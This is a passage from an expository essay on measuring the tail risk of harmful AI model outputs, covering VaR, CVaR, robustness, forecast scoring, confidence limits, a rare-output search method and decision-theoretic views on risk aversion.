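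VaR is unaffected here only because the errors are too few to reach the quantile. If the judge wrongly gave 100 to 1.2% of the harmless outputs, VaR at 99% would rise from 10 to 100. VaR would also have stayed at 10 if the 0.45% of outputs that scored 100 had really been that harmful, so its insensitivity to a few mistaken scores also makes it insensitive to a few real disasters.

False alarms matter most for the safest models. If the same judge scores a perfectly safe model, 0.5% of its outputs get a score of 100 and its CVaR at 95% is 10, the same as model A's true value. An evaluator can remove most false alarms with little work by having people reread the 50 outputs in the tail. Rereading the tail doesn't help with harmful outputs that the judge missed. If the judge gave half of model B's harmful outputs a score of 0, CVaR at 95% would fall from 20 to 10. A person rereading the outputs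 marked harmless would have to read about 200 to find one mistake.

### Robustness and tail sensitivity

*Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) studies this problem for banks that estimate risk from past losses. It uses a definition by the statistician Frank Hampel, under which an estimate is robust if a small change in the distribution that produces the data makes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates. The size of a change is measured by a distance between distributions. The usual distance depends on how many scores change but hardly at all on how far they move, so changing 0.45% of scores is a small change whether they go to 100 or to a million.

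By this standard, VaR is robust except where the quantile is ambiguous, but no law-invariant coherent measure is robust, not even the mean. Cont and colleagues concluded that subadditivity and robustness conflict, and that replacing VaR with CVaR makes risk estimates less robust. They also found that a measure's sensitivity can depend on how it is estimated.

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, give a short proof of the conflict. In the minimization formula, the sum for any fixed threshold is linear in the probabilities. CVaR is the smallest of these sums, so it is concave in the probabilities, which means that the CVaR of a mixture of two distributions is at least the mixture of their CVaRs. Now replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the outputs with outputs that always score $\kappa$. The CVaR of a constant is that constant, so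 the new CVaR is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X) + \varepsilon\kappa.$$

This grows without bound as $\kappa$ increases, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The argument extends to every spectral measure. It also extends to every law-invariant coherent measure when outcomes are finely divisible, because each such measure is the largest value over a set of spectral measures. Concavity is also why the average estimate of model B's CVaR at 99% is too low.

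Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that Hampel's definition of robustness is poorly suited to risk measurement. Two distributions can be very close by the usual distance and have completely different tails, so a measure that is robust in this sense must be nearly insensitive to the tail. They mention the financial crisis as a reminder of the consequences of misjudging the tail. They also consider the division into robust and non-robust measures artificial.

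Their alternative adds a second term to the distance, the difference between the two distributions' averages of $|X|^p$. Moving 0.45% of scores to a million is then a large change, so a measure may respond to it strongly and still count as robust. The index of robustness is $1/p$ for the smallest $p$ at which the measure counts as robust, so a measure that needs a larger $p$ is less robust. This is also the smallest $p$ for which a finite average of $|X|^p$ guarantees that the measure is finite.

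The mean and CVaR have an index of 1, the highest possible for a convex law-invariant measure. The index is 1/2 for the square-root distortion and for the mean plus the upper semideviation, and 0 for the worst-case score. VaR is robust in Hampel's sense, so its index is infinite. Krätschmer and colleagues conclude that moving from VaR to CVaR gives up some robustness but not all.

The index is of little use to an evaluator with a 100-point scale. It is the same for CVaR at 95% and at 99%, although the same judge errors can shift CVaR at 99% five times as far. The impossibility result that started the debate depends on scores that can grow without limit. On a 100-point scale, a small share $\varepsilon$ of wrong scores can move a distortion measure by at most $100\,g(\varepsilon)$, which shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$ whenever $g$ is concave and has no jump at zero. CVaR is therefore robust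 on such a scale even by Hampel's definition, but the worst-case score is not. VaR can be less stable than CVaR. If one more of model B's 1,000 outputs becomes harmful, its CVaR at 95% rises from 20 to 22, while its VaR at 99% rises from 0 to 100.

Gaps like model B's become more likely when a developer trains a model to have a low VaR. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) proves that VaR loses robustness when someone chooses the position that minimizes it, because the optimal position always has a jump at the quantile. When model A's developer made fifty harmful outputs harmless and let the other fifty reach 100, the model got a 95% VaR of 0. Exactly 5% of its outputs now have a harm of 100, so one more such output in a thousand would raise its VaR to 100.

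### Comparing forecasts of risk

Robustness concerns how well an estimate withstands errors in the data. Wang and Ziegel distinguish it from elicitability, which means that some penalty rule gives the correct forecast the lowest expected penalty. The mean, for example, is elicitable but not robust in Hampel's sense. VaR is also elicitable, but CVaR on its own is not.

An example shows why. Model A's CVaR at 95% is 10. So is the CVaR of a model that scores 100 on 0.5% of its outputs and 0 on the rest. Suppose that a penalty rule existed for which the true CVaR always had the lowest average penalty. A forecast of 10 would then be the best one for each of these models. Now suppose half of a service's answers come from each model. The average penalty for any forecast is the average of its penalties for the two models, so 10 would be the best forecast for the service as well. But 0.25% of the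 service's answers score 100 and 5% score 10, so its CVaR at 95% is

$$\frac{0.0025 \times 100 + 0.0475 \times 10}{0.05} = 14.5.$$

The rule would reward a wrong forecast, so it cannot exist.

VaR and CVaR can be scored together, as Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) explain in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*. The minimization formula leads to one such rule. Let $v$ be the forecast of VaR, $e$ the forecast of CVaR, which must be positive, and $x$ the score of a later output. The penalty is

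$$\log e + \frac{w}{e}, \qquad w = v + \frac{\max(x - v,\,0)}{1-p}.$$

For any $e$, the average of $w$ is smallest when $v$ is the true VaR, and that minimum is the true CVaR. With $v$ at the true VaR, the penalty is lowest when $e$ equals the true CVaR.

For model A at 95%, the correct forecast is 10 for both VaR and CVaR, and its average penalty is 3.30. A forecaster who gets VaR right but puts CVaR at 20 has a penalty of 3.50. One who gets CVaR right but puts VaR at 0 does worse, with a penalty of 4.30, because $w$ then averages 20. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that only joint forecasts of the two numbers can be compared. It also shows that spectral measures that mix finitely many CVaRs can be scored together with a list of other quantities.

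*What is the best risk measure in practice* (2013) describes a two-step alternative for continuous distributions. The evaluator first fixes a VaR forecast, then treats CVaR as the mean of the scores at or above it and checks the CVaR forecast with a squared-error penalty. This fails for harm scores, as the common formula for CVaR does, because so many outputs share a score.

Fissler and colleagues recommend comparing two forecasters by applying a standard statistical test to their average penalties. The traditional check in banking instead tests whether a forecast is correct, and a bank passes unless the data prove its forecast wrong. An AI developer and an outside evaluator could both forecast a model's VaR and CVaR before release, and the scores of later outputs would show which forecast was better, provided that the same judge scored them all.

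### Confidence limits for any distortion measure

A developer may want more than a standard error, namely a guarantee that a model's risk is below a target. This is the purpose of the filter that Chen and colleagues put on Llama 2 7B, which discards answers that a machine judge scores above a cutoff. They choose the cutoff as follows:

1. For each prompt in a calibration set, sample many answers, and drop those that are of poor quality or nearly repeat another answer.
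2. Get a machine score and a human score for every remaining answer.
3. For each possible cutoff, keep the answers whose machine score is below it, and give the prompt the highest human score among them. If no answer is left, the model declines to reply and the prompt scores 0.
4. Sort the prompts' scores and compute the chosen distortion measure, with its weights on the sorted scores.
5. Add a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors, for 95% confidence.
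6. Choose the highest cutoff for which this upper limit is below the target, and for which it is also below the target at every lower cutoff.

After release, the system samples answers to each prompt until one has a machine score below the cutoff.

The guarantee follows from step 3. Raising the cutoff can only add answers, so the risk rises with the cutoff and equals the target at exactly one point. The method chooses too high a cutoff only if the upper limit at that point falls below the true risk, which happens about 5% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the machine judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge leads to a stricter cutoff, so the developer has to sample more answers per prompt.

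Chen and colleagues compare their limits with those of a predecessor, Quantile Risk Control (Snell and colleagues, 2022), which computes an upper limit for every quantile at once and then applies the weights to those limits. One version uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the gap between the sample's distribution function and the true one. With 1,000 outputs and 95% confidence, the bound is 4.3 percentage points at every score. After a clean test of that size, the evaluator must therefore allow for 4.3% of outputs scoring 100, so the limit on CVaR at 95% is 86, compared with 6 from the direct calculation. Another version, based on the Berk–Jones statistic, is tighter at the extremes.

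Both versions cover all distortion measures simultaneously, so an evaluator may choose a measure after seeing the data. This simultaneous coverage makes the limits looser than necessary for any one measure.

The experiments used 6,000 prompts to choose the cutoff and 4,000 to test it. Detoxify, a classifier, stood in for human raters, and the machine judges were three copies of it that the researchers had retrained on skewed data. The rank correlation between the copies' scores and the original's was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78. The researchers set targets from 0.15 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, for CVaR at 50%, 75% and 90%. All three ways of computing the limit kept CVaR below the target. The researchers' own method came closest to the target and needed the fewest samples per prompt, and its advantage grew with the CVaR level. The number of samples also fell when the judge's scores correlated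 more strongly with Detoxify's.

These results support the method for common kinds of harm. Even at the 90% level, the calibration tail held about 600 prompts. The paper's introduction claims guarantees for finite samples, but the main theorem holds only in the limit of large samples and assumes scores that vary continuously. Rare, severe failures violate both conditions. For model B, 37% of samples of 100 outputs contain no harmful output, so the CVaR estimate and its standard error are both 0. The method's upper limit is then also 0, although the true value is 20, so a stated 95% limit is wrong at least 37% of the time. For tests with few or no failures, the direct calculation from the failure rate is safer.

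The printed formula for the general standard error also omits the gaps between the sorted scores, so it would give every model the same margin of error. The separate formula for CVaR does not have this problem. Chen and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only prompts from the same population as the calibration set.

### Reaching rare outputs in steps

Confidence limits show how little a test has revealed about the tail, but they add no data there. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that collects more data from the tail. RARETRAP searches for worse requests while keeping track of how probable they are, whereas importance sampling changes how the model answers a fixed request and extreme-value forecasts extrapolate from the worst requests seen. The method needs only the model's answers, so it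 also works on commercial models.

It estimates the probability that an answer reaches a severity threshold. Eshra and colleagues measured two wasteful behaviors, answers of 20,000 tokens or more and answers that repeat themselves almost completely.

The search needs a distribution of prompts with known probabilities that allows small steps between prompts. To generate a prompt, the program draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converts them into 40 tokens. The vocabulary comes from a surrogate language model, and the conversion uses that model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. Slightly different random numbers give the same prompt or a similar one.

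The search for long answers from Qwen3-14B, with the model as its own surrogate, went as follows. The program sampled 1,000 prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 440 tokens. It kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to their underlying numbers, rejecting any change that led to an answer below 440 tokens, until it had 1,000 prompts from this region. The longest tenth of their answers had at least 645 tokens, and the program repeated the procedure from there. In the third set, 331 of the 1,000 answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is the product of the steps:

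$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.331 = 0.00331.$$

This took 2,800 answers, because each new set reuses 100 old ones. The same number of ordinary samples would have contained about nine answers of that length. The advantage grows as the event gets rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was 0.0335% after 3,700 answers, and 3,700 ordinary samples would have contained about one such answer.

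The intermediate thresholds of 440 and 645 tokens estimate the VaR of answer length at 90% and 99%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the VaR at 90%, 99% and 99.9% was about 880, 1,700 and 8,100 tokens. An evaluator could estimate CVaR at 99% by averaging the severities in the third set, all of which lie in the worst 1%. Eshra and colleagues do not report such averages, and their limit on answer length would make them too low.

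They checked their method against ordinary sampling in four cases, with five runs in each, and the averages fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the direct estimates. They claim accuracy only for the probabilities this check covered.

Applying the method to harm would require a judge that gives finely graded scores. Answer length increases one token at a time, so the search can nearly always move to a slightly worse answer. Model B's outputs, however, score only 0 or 100. The worst tenth of a first sample would include many outputs that score 0, so the first threshold would be 0, every prompt would pass it, and the search would make no progress. Less extreme scores can also tie, and Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias the estimate. Their program does not correct for them.

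The result also depends heavily on the surrogate. The estimated probability that Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gives an overlong answer was 54.5% with the model as its own surrogate and 0.93% with Qwen3-0.6B. The same switch raised the estimate for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 1.9% to 9.0%, which reversed the ranking of the two models. A fair comparison requires a shared surrogate, because a model that is its own surrogate is tested on different prompts from every other model. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for all ten open models, the probability of an overlong answer ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

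Even with a shared surrogate, the size of the differences between models is uncertain. Eshra and colleagues tested two recent models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, with two shared surrogates. Nemotron was more likely to repeat itself with both surrogates, but by a factor of 1.2 with one and 7 with the other.

Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often users would see the behavior. Their prompts are token strings that need not form sentences, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of those first sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. To estimate risk in actual use, an evaluator would have to replace the surrogate's distribution with one that resembles real requests and still allows small steps between prompts.

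## One output, one user or the whole deployment

A bank that measures a portfolio's risk over the next month sees only one outcome from the distribution of possible losses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, is then the average loss in a bad month, which may never come. A deployed model produces millions of outputs, which cover nearly the whole distribution. If model B produces a million independent outputs, about 10,000 will score 100, and the count will almost certainly fall between 9,600 and 10,400.

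For the developer, model B's CVaR of 20 at the 95% level is therefore the average score of the worst 50,000 outputs, and such outputs are almost certain to occur. The remaining risk depends on whether the evaluator adds up harm over one output, one person or the whole deployment.

### The average over a million outputs

The standard deviation of one of model B's scores is 9.95. The average of a million independent scores has a standard deviation a thousand times smaller, and its distribution is very close to normal. The CVaR of a normal distribution at 95% lies 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the CVaR of model B's average harm per output is

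$$1 + 2.06 \times 0.00995 \approx 1.02.$$

In the worst 5% of such deployments, model B produces about 10,205 harmful outputs on average, compared with the expected 10,000. The same calculation gives 1.006 for model A and 1.014 for model C, so the three models are nearly tied, as they are in the mean.

Now suppose that model B's failures have one shared cause, such as a faulty update. With probability 1% every output scores 100, and otherwise every output scores 0. Each output on its own has the same distribution as before, but the average is now 100 with probability 1%, so the CVaR of the average at 95% is 20. It is 20 even if the update breaks only some outputs, for example if it has a 5% chance of making a fifth of them harmful, which again gives each output a 1% chance of failing.

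The CVaR of average harm across the deployment can't be higher than 20, because subadditivity and homogeneity imply that the CVaR of an average is at most the average of the separate CVaRs. A developer who knows nothing about how failures depend on each other can therefore use the single-output figure as an upper limit for the whole deployment. This limit is close to the true figure only when failures occur together, and it is about twenty times too high when they are independent.

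Even a little dependence between failures can substantially raise the CVaR of the average. Suppose a shared cause that breaks everything with probability 0.1% accounts for a tenth of model B's failure rate, and the other failures are independent. The CVaR of the average is then about 2.9, almost three times its value without the shared cause.

Errors in the evaluator's estimate also act like a shared cause. If she estimated model B's mean from 1,000 independent outputs, her standard error is 0.31, more than 30 times the standard deviation of the average of a million outputs, which is 0.01. If the true mean is 1.5, all million outputs come from a model with that mean, so producing more of them does not reduce her error.

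### What one user meets

Most people see only a few of a model's outputs. Suppose the million outputs go to 100,000 users, ten each, and failures are independent. A user of model B sees no harmful output with probability $0.99^{10}$, so 9.6% of users see at least one. For model A, 65.1% of users do.

| Model | Users who meet a harmful output | Average total harm to those users | Average total harm to the worst-off 5% of all users |
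|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.1% | 15.4 | 32.9 |
| B | 9.6% | 104.6 | 108.8 |
| C | 18.3% | 54.7 | 67.1 |

The average user suffers a total harm of 10 under each model. A developer who wants to harm as few people as possible would choose B, and one who wants to spare people severe harm would choose A.

The last column is CVaR at 95% across users. Dividing it by ten gives harm per output, which is 10.9 for model B. This figure falls as people use the model more, because differences in luck between users average out over many outputs. If each user received 1,000 outputs, nearly everyone would receive a harmful one, and the worst-off 5% would suffer about 1.7 per output.

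Harm does not average out across users when the same people keep getting the failures. For example, a model might answer badly whenever someone writes in a particular dialect or asks about a particular illness. The table compares three ways model B's failures could occur, all with the same distribution for a single output.

| How the failures occur | Users harmed | Harm per output, worst-off 5% of users | CVaR at 95% of the deployment's average |
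|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.6% | 10.9 | 1.02 |
| On every output, for one user in 100 | 1% | 20 | 1.07 |
| For everyone at once, with probability 1% | all or none | 100 or 0 | 20 |

In the second case, the developer's total is almost as predictable as in the first, although a thousand or so people get only harmful outputs. In the third, all users are affected alike, and the uncertainty is about the whole deployment. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases by testing single outputs, and would have to sample many outputs for the same kind of user and look separately for causes that could affect everyone.

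### How people share the harm

The worst 5% of a distribution of users are people, so a tail measure across users describes how unequally they share the harm. A spectral measure, which weights quantiles by rank, then weights people by their rank in harm. Its weights must never decrease toward the worst end of the distribution, so a worse-off person never counts for less than a better-off one.

Economists use the same construction for incomes. In 1981 John Weymark studied generalized Gini measures, which rank people by income and give the greatest weight to the poorest. With harm, the worst-off people have the highest numbers, so the greatest weight goes to the highest numbers instead of the lowest.

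The ordinary Gini coefficient corresponds to the linear spectrum $2q$. Let $X$ be the total harm to a random person and $G$ the Gini coefficient of harm, which is 0 when everyone suffers equally and approaches 1 when a tiny minority suffers everything. Then

$$\int_0^1 F^{-1}(q)\,2q\,dq = \mathbb{E}[X]\,(1+G).$$

The left side is the expected harm to the worse-off of two random people. This equals the mean plus half the expected difference between them. The Gini coefficient is defined as that half-difference divided by the mean. For users with ten independent outputs each, it is 0.50 for model A, 0.83 for C and 0.91 for B. Increasing the mean harm of 10 by these proportions gives measures of 15.0, 18.3 and 19.1.

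Every spectral measure satisfies a principle that economists apply to income transfers. Moving some harm from a worse-off person to a better-off one never raises the measure, as long as their order does not reverse. CVaR at 95% satisfies this only weakly, because it stays the same when both people are in the worst-off 5%. The measure with a linear spectrum falls after any such transfer.

An evaluator may have reason to look at the tail of the distribution of harm across users even when the total harm is certain, because she may think that a harm of 100 to one person is worse than a harm of 1 to each of a hundred people. But she then has to compare harm between people and add up the harm from each person's outputs. She also needs to know how many outputs each person receives, which she can't learn from testing the model.

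Law invariance also has a drawback here, because the measure is the same whether the people harmed are a random selection of users or the speakers of one dialect. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a similar complaint about expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, which ranks options by their average value. If one of two people must suffer a harm, the theory appears to rank choosing one of them directly and tossing a fair coin equally, though the coin seems fairer.

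### Samuelson's colleague and the hundred bets

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss. Each could pick a side, and would win \$200 if it came up and lose \$100 if it did not. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Stefánsson calculates in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that the 100 bets have an expected gain of \$5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

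Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, proved that a person who maximizes expected utility cannot have both preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. He would refuse the hundredth bet whatever the result of the first 99, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The reluctance builds up over repeated bets. Suppose that losing \$100 multiplies someone's distress by 5/3 and gaining \$200 multiplies it by 0.36, at any level of wealth. One bet with even odds multiplies the expected distress by $(5/3 + 0.36)/2 \approx 1.013$. A hundred independent bets multiply it by $1.013^{100}$, or about 3.8, so this person would find the series much worse than a single bet, even though it would almost certainly make them richer.

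The entropic measure performs this calculation for harm:

$$R(X) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big].$$

The expected exponential of a sum of independent harms is the product of their expected exponentials, so their risks add. With $\theta = 0.01$, the risk of one output is 1.05 for model A and 1.70 for model B, and the risk of the total harm from a million independent outputs is 1.05 million for A and 1.70 million for B. An evaluator who applies this measure to total harm therefore prefers A by the same proportion at any scale. With CVaR, the preference nearly disappears at large scale when failures are independent.

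Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying his theorem too broadly, because a long series of bets may be worth taking if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher wealth and the distress at lower wealth is not infinite. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) went further and showed that accepting a series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite usual.

Stefánsson replies to those who conclude from the theorem that turning down the single bet is irrational. He shows that the strongest version of the argument needs a principle called event-wise dominance. Here the principle requires anyone who would rather not add the hundredth bet after each possible result of the first 99 to prefer 99 bets to 100. People who think that risk aversion can be rational have reason to reject this, since how risky a bet is may depend on what else is still uncertain. CVaR also violates the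 principle, as in the example of the agent whose plan had a risk of 12.5 at the start and 10 after either result of its first step.

Stefánsson acknowledges a drawback to rejecting the principle. The same bet can then be unacceptable alone but acceptable as part of a bundle, so someone has to decide whether to judge it alone or as part of the bundle. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if people judge long courses of action instead of single choices, a well-known theory that allows for risk aversion gives approximately the same recommendations as expected utility theory.

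Samuelson also argued, contrary to a common belief, that insurance reduces each owner's risk by dividing losses among more owners, not by covering more ships. An insurer that covers twice as many ships can lose twice as much. He suggested that his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of \$1 against \$2.

The CVaR of model B's total harm exceeds the mean by 19 points for one output and by about 20,500 for a million independent outputs. The excess per output shrinks to 0.02 only because the total is divided by a million. Insurance on a pool of ships spreads a loss so that each owner pays a small share, but averaging over outputs doesn't spread the harm, and the 10,000 harmful outputs still do their full damage to the people who receive them. The average is a good measure of the developer's uncertainty, but it would be a good measure of the users' risk only if something like compensation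 spread the harm among them.

### Whose attitude to risk an artificial agent should have

Samuelson's colleague was offered one bet and could only imagine taking a hundred, but the designer of an artificial agent, a system that acts without continuous human input, decides many bets at once. This raises what Thoma calls the moral proxy problem, the question of whom the agent makes decisions for. They may be "low-level" people, such as an individual user, or "high-level" people, such as designers and regulators, who control many agents at once.

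One of Thoma's examples is a rescue center that can send its team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who decides 100 independent cases like this at once can expect to save 150 people by always gambling and 100 by never gambling. The chance that always gambling saves fewer than 100 is 1 in 2,300, the same as for Samuelson's bet, because each gamble saves either two more people than the certain rescue or one fewer.

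In her other example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. At any level above 99.8%, staying has the lower CVaR for a single decision because it can kill at most one person. Over 100,000 independent decisions, the ranking at the 99.9% level reverses. Staying has a CVaR of about 360 deaths and an expected 300 deaths, while changing lanes has a CVaR of about 270 and an expected 200.

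Thoma concludes that an agent acting for individual users should sometimes be risk averse, while one acting for designers should be risk neutral in each decision. A compromise does not work, because the designer has to frame the decision one way or the other before solving it. Users also have no reason to accept the designer's view for the sake of coordination, since a uniform policy does not change the odds in any one user's case.

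She gives arguments for both sides. People reasonably disagree about risk, which favors letting users set the level of caution themselves, as some writers propose for the ethical settings of cars. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for gambles that make sense only across thousands of cases. But designers do determine thousands of cases, and to act for cautious users they would have to ignore that the overall result is almost certainly worse. Letting designers decide, however, gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make.

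Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, suggest that how much risk an agent should take depends on its role. An assistant that arranges meetings and writes emails in someone's name represents that person and should take risks as they would. An agent sold as a tool can have a level of risk that its developer sets and discloses, as investment firms do when they offer a menu of portfolios. Even for agents that represent users, they consider limiting what users may choose, because reckless agents can harm other people. These limits matter most for harmful outputs, since a user's willingness to take risks is little reason to expose a third party to them.

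In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao defends the designer's view even for a person who will face a decision only once. Zhao argues that each choice belongs to a long series of different choices, made over a lifetime or by many people, and that all but the most risk-averse would want the option with the highest expected value chosen every time. If the series should guide the single choice, they should choose that option now. By Samuelson's theorem, the exceptions must include anyone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse the single gamble however earlier gambles had turned out. Zhao also excludes cases where an option violates a moral constraint, including constraints on actively imposing risks of harm. Deploying a model that will harm some of its users may violate such a constraint, so the argument does not settle whether to deploy it.

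The argument from large numbers also requires that harms add up instead of compounding. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a person who repeatedly bets everything they own on a coin toss, tripling it on heads and losing it on tails. After ten tosses, the expected fortune is about 58 times the original, but there is a 99.9% chance that the person has nothing left. An agent that uses the result of one risky action to take a larger one is in a similar position, so the average over many actions is a poor guide to how it will end up.

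Thoma's calculations assume that cases are independent, which may not be true of a fleet that runs the same software. Suppose the rescue center's 50% chance comes entirely from doubt about whether its avalanche model is correct. If the same model guides all 100 centers, always gambling has an equal chance of saving 300 people or nobody. The designer then faces the single rescue decision on a larger scale, with the same reasons for caution as the person deciding at one center. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems are often correlated, and cite the sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading.

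## The attitude toward risk in each measure

An evaluator who chooses a risk measure is also deciding how cautious a developer or an agent should be, even if she doesn't notice. Models A and B both have a mean harm of 1, but an evaluator could consider A safer for either of two reasons. She may believe that a score of 100 represents more than ten times the damage of a score of 10. Or she may accept the scores as proportional to damage and still want to give more weight to a model's worst outputs.

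### Stretching the scores

The first reason leads to expected disutility. The evaluator converts each score $x$ into a disutility $d(x)$, which measures how bad that score is, and averages the disutilities. She is risk averse if each additional point of harm adds more disutility than the one before. One choice is $d(x) = x^2$, the squaring that made B ten times as harmful as A.

The entropic measure is of this kind. It averages the disutility $d(x) = e^{\theta x}$ and converts the result back into a score. With $\theta = 0.05$, disutility doubles about every 14 points, rising from 1 at a score of 0 to 148 at a score of 100. Model B's average disutility is $0.99 + 0.01 \times 148.4 = 2.47$, which corresponds to a score of 18.1. The same calculation gives 1.3 for A and 4.0 for C.

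The effect of $\theta$ depends on the units of the scale. If the evaluator switches to a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves $\theta$ at 0.05, model B's risk is 0.01025, which is barely above its mean of 0.01 and reflects almost none of her caution. She would need $\theta = 5$ to express the same attitude.

### Weighting the ranks

The second reason leads to distortion measures, which leave the scores unchanged and weight them by rank. Wang and Ziegel trace the use of distorted probabilities in utility theory to the economist John Quiggin (1982), whose work preceded that of Yaari and Schmeidler. They describe rank weighting as the dual of expected utility. If someone pools equal numbers of outputs from two models, the expected disutility of the pool is the average of the two models' expected disutilities. A distortion measure has this property when someone averages the models' quantile functions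 instead of pooling their outputs.

An output's contribution to expected disutility depends only on its own score, but its contribution to a rank-weighted measure also depends on the model's other outputs. For example, an output that scores 10 and falls in model A's worst 5% adds 0.2 to the model's conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 95% level. If fifty other outputs scored 100, they would make up the worst 5%, and this output would add nothing.

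The entropic and rank-weighted measures can agree on small harms but differ widely on large ones. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model that scores 0 or 10 with equal chance is as bad as one that always scores 6. The entropic measure matches this judgment if $\theta$ is about 0.082, and it then gives a model that scores 0 or 100 with equal chance a value of 91.6. A rank-weighted measure matches the same judgment if it puts 60% of the weight on the worse half of the outputs, and it gives the 0-or-100 model a value of 60.

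Armendt (2013), in *On Risk and Rationality*, cites a theorem of the economist Matthew Rabin as strong evidence that curved utility cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. If curved utility alone explained modest caution about small gambles, it would also imply extreme caution about large ones. But an evaluator who thinks that harm compounds may want that extreme caution.

### Buchak's squared probability

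The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people can be cautious in both ways at once. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it:

$$u(x_1) + \sum_{j=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least as good as } x_j)\big)\,\big(u(x_j) - u(x_{j-1})\big).$$

Here $u$ is the utility of an outcome, and the outcomes are ordered from worst to best. The function $r$ expresses the person's attitude to risk. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak imagines a person named Rhoda, for whom $r(p) = p^2$. A coin toss that pays 100 or nothing is worth 25 to Rhoda, because she counts the 50% chance of getting 100 as 25%.

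To apply this to harm, let the utility of an output be 100 minus its harm score. Model B's worst output has a utility of 0, and with probability 0.99 its output is better by 100. Rhoda counts that probability as $0.99^2 = 0.9801$, so she values the model at 98.01, which is 1.99 less than a harmless model's value of 100. The linear spectrum $2q$ also gave model B a risk of 1.99.

The two rules agree for every model. If a share $u$ of outputs exceeds some harm score, the remaining $1-u$ do not, and Rhoda counts that share as $(1-u)^2$. The weight left for the harmful share is

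$$g(u) = 1 - (1-u)^2 = 2u - u^2,$$

which is the distortion function of the spectrum $2q$. In general, $g(u) = 1 - r(1-u)$, so a convex $r$ corresponds to a concave $g$, and both express risk aversion. Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, has these labels reversed and describes a concave $r$ as risk averse.

### What each measure rewards

Two changes show each measure's attitude toward risk. In the first, the developer of model A makes half of the model's 100 harmful outputs harmless. In the second, model B's ten harmful outputs become ten times as harmful and score 1,000 on a scale with no upper limit.

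| Measure | A, half the harmful outputs removed | B, harmful outputs raised to 1,000 | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 10 | Only the total harm matters |
| Value at risk (VaR) at 95% | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Harm in fewer than 5% of outputs does not matter |
| CVaR at 95% | 10 → 10 | 20 → 200 | Only the worst 5% matters, and all of it equally |
| Linear spectrum | 1.90 → 0.98 | 1.99 → 19.9 | Every output matters, and worse ranks matter more |
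| Worst-case score | 10 → 10 | 100 → 1,000 | Only the worst output matters |
| Entropic, $\theta = 0.05$ | 1.3 → 0.6 | 18.1 → 908 | Each additional point matters more than the last |

CVaR stays the same when the developer of model A removes half the harm, because the 50 harmful outputs that remain still fill the worst 5%. This makes sense for someone who fears that the failing requests could become 20 times as common after release, since every output could then be harmful with or without that improvement. Each further harmful output the developer removes lowers CVaR by 0.2 and the mean by 0.01.

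VaR at 95% has the opposite fault. It falls as much after half the work on model A as it would after all of it, and it does not change when model B's harm increases tenfold.

When model B's harm rises tenfold, the entropic measure rises fiftyfold, to nearly the worst-case score. Every other measure in the table either rises exactly tenfold or stays the same.

The worst-case score follows the maximin rule, which Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, connects to political philosophy. John Rawls used maximin to derive a theory of justice based on concern for the worst-off members of a community. John Harsanyi assumed instead that rational people maximize expected utility, and concluded that they would prefer utilitarian arrangements. Similarly, two evaluators can accept the same harm scores but judge a model differently because they use different rules for choosing under uncertainty.

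### The independence axiom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. Much of the dispute concerns the independence axiom. Suppose an evaluator rates one model as safer than another. A service will send a fixed share of its requests to whichever model she picks, and the rest to the same third model either way. According to the axiom, neither the share nor the third model should change her ranking.

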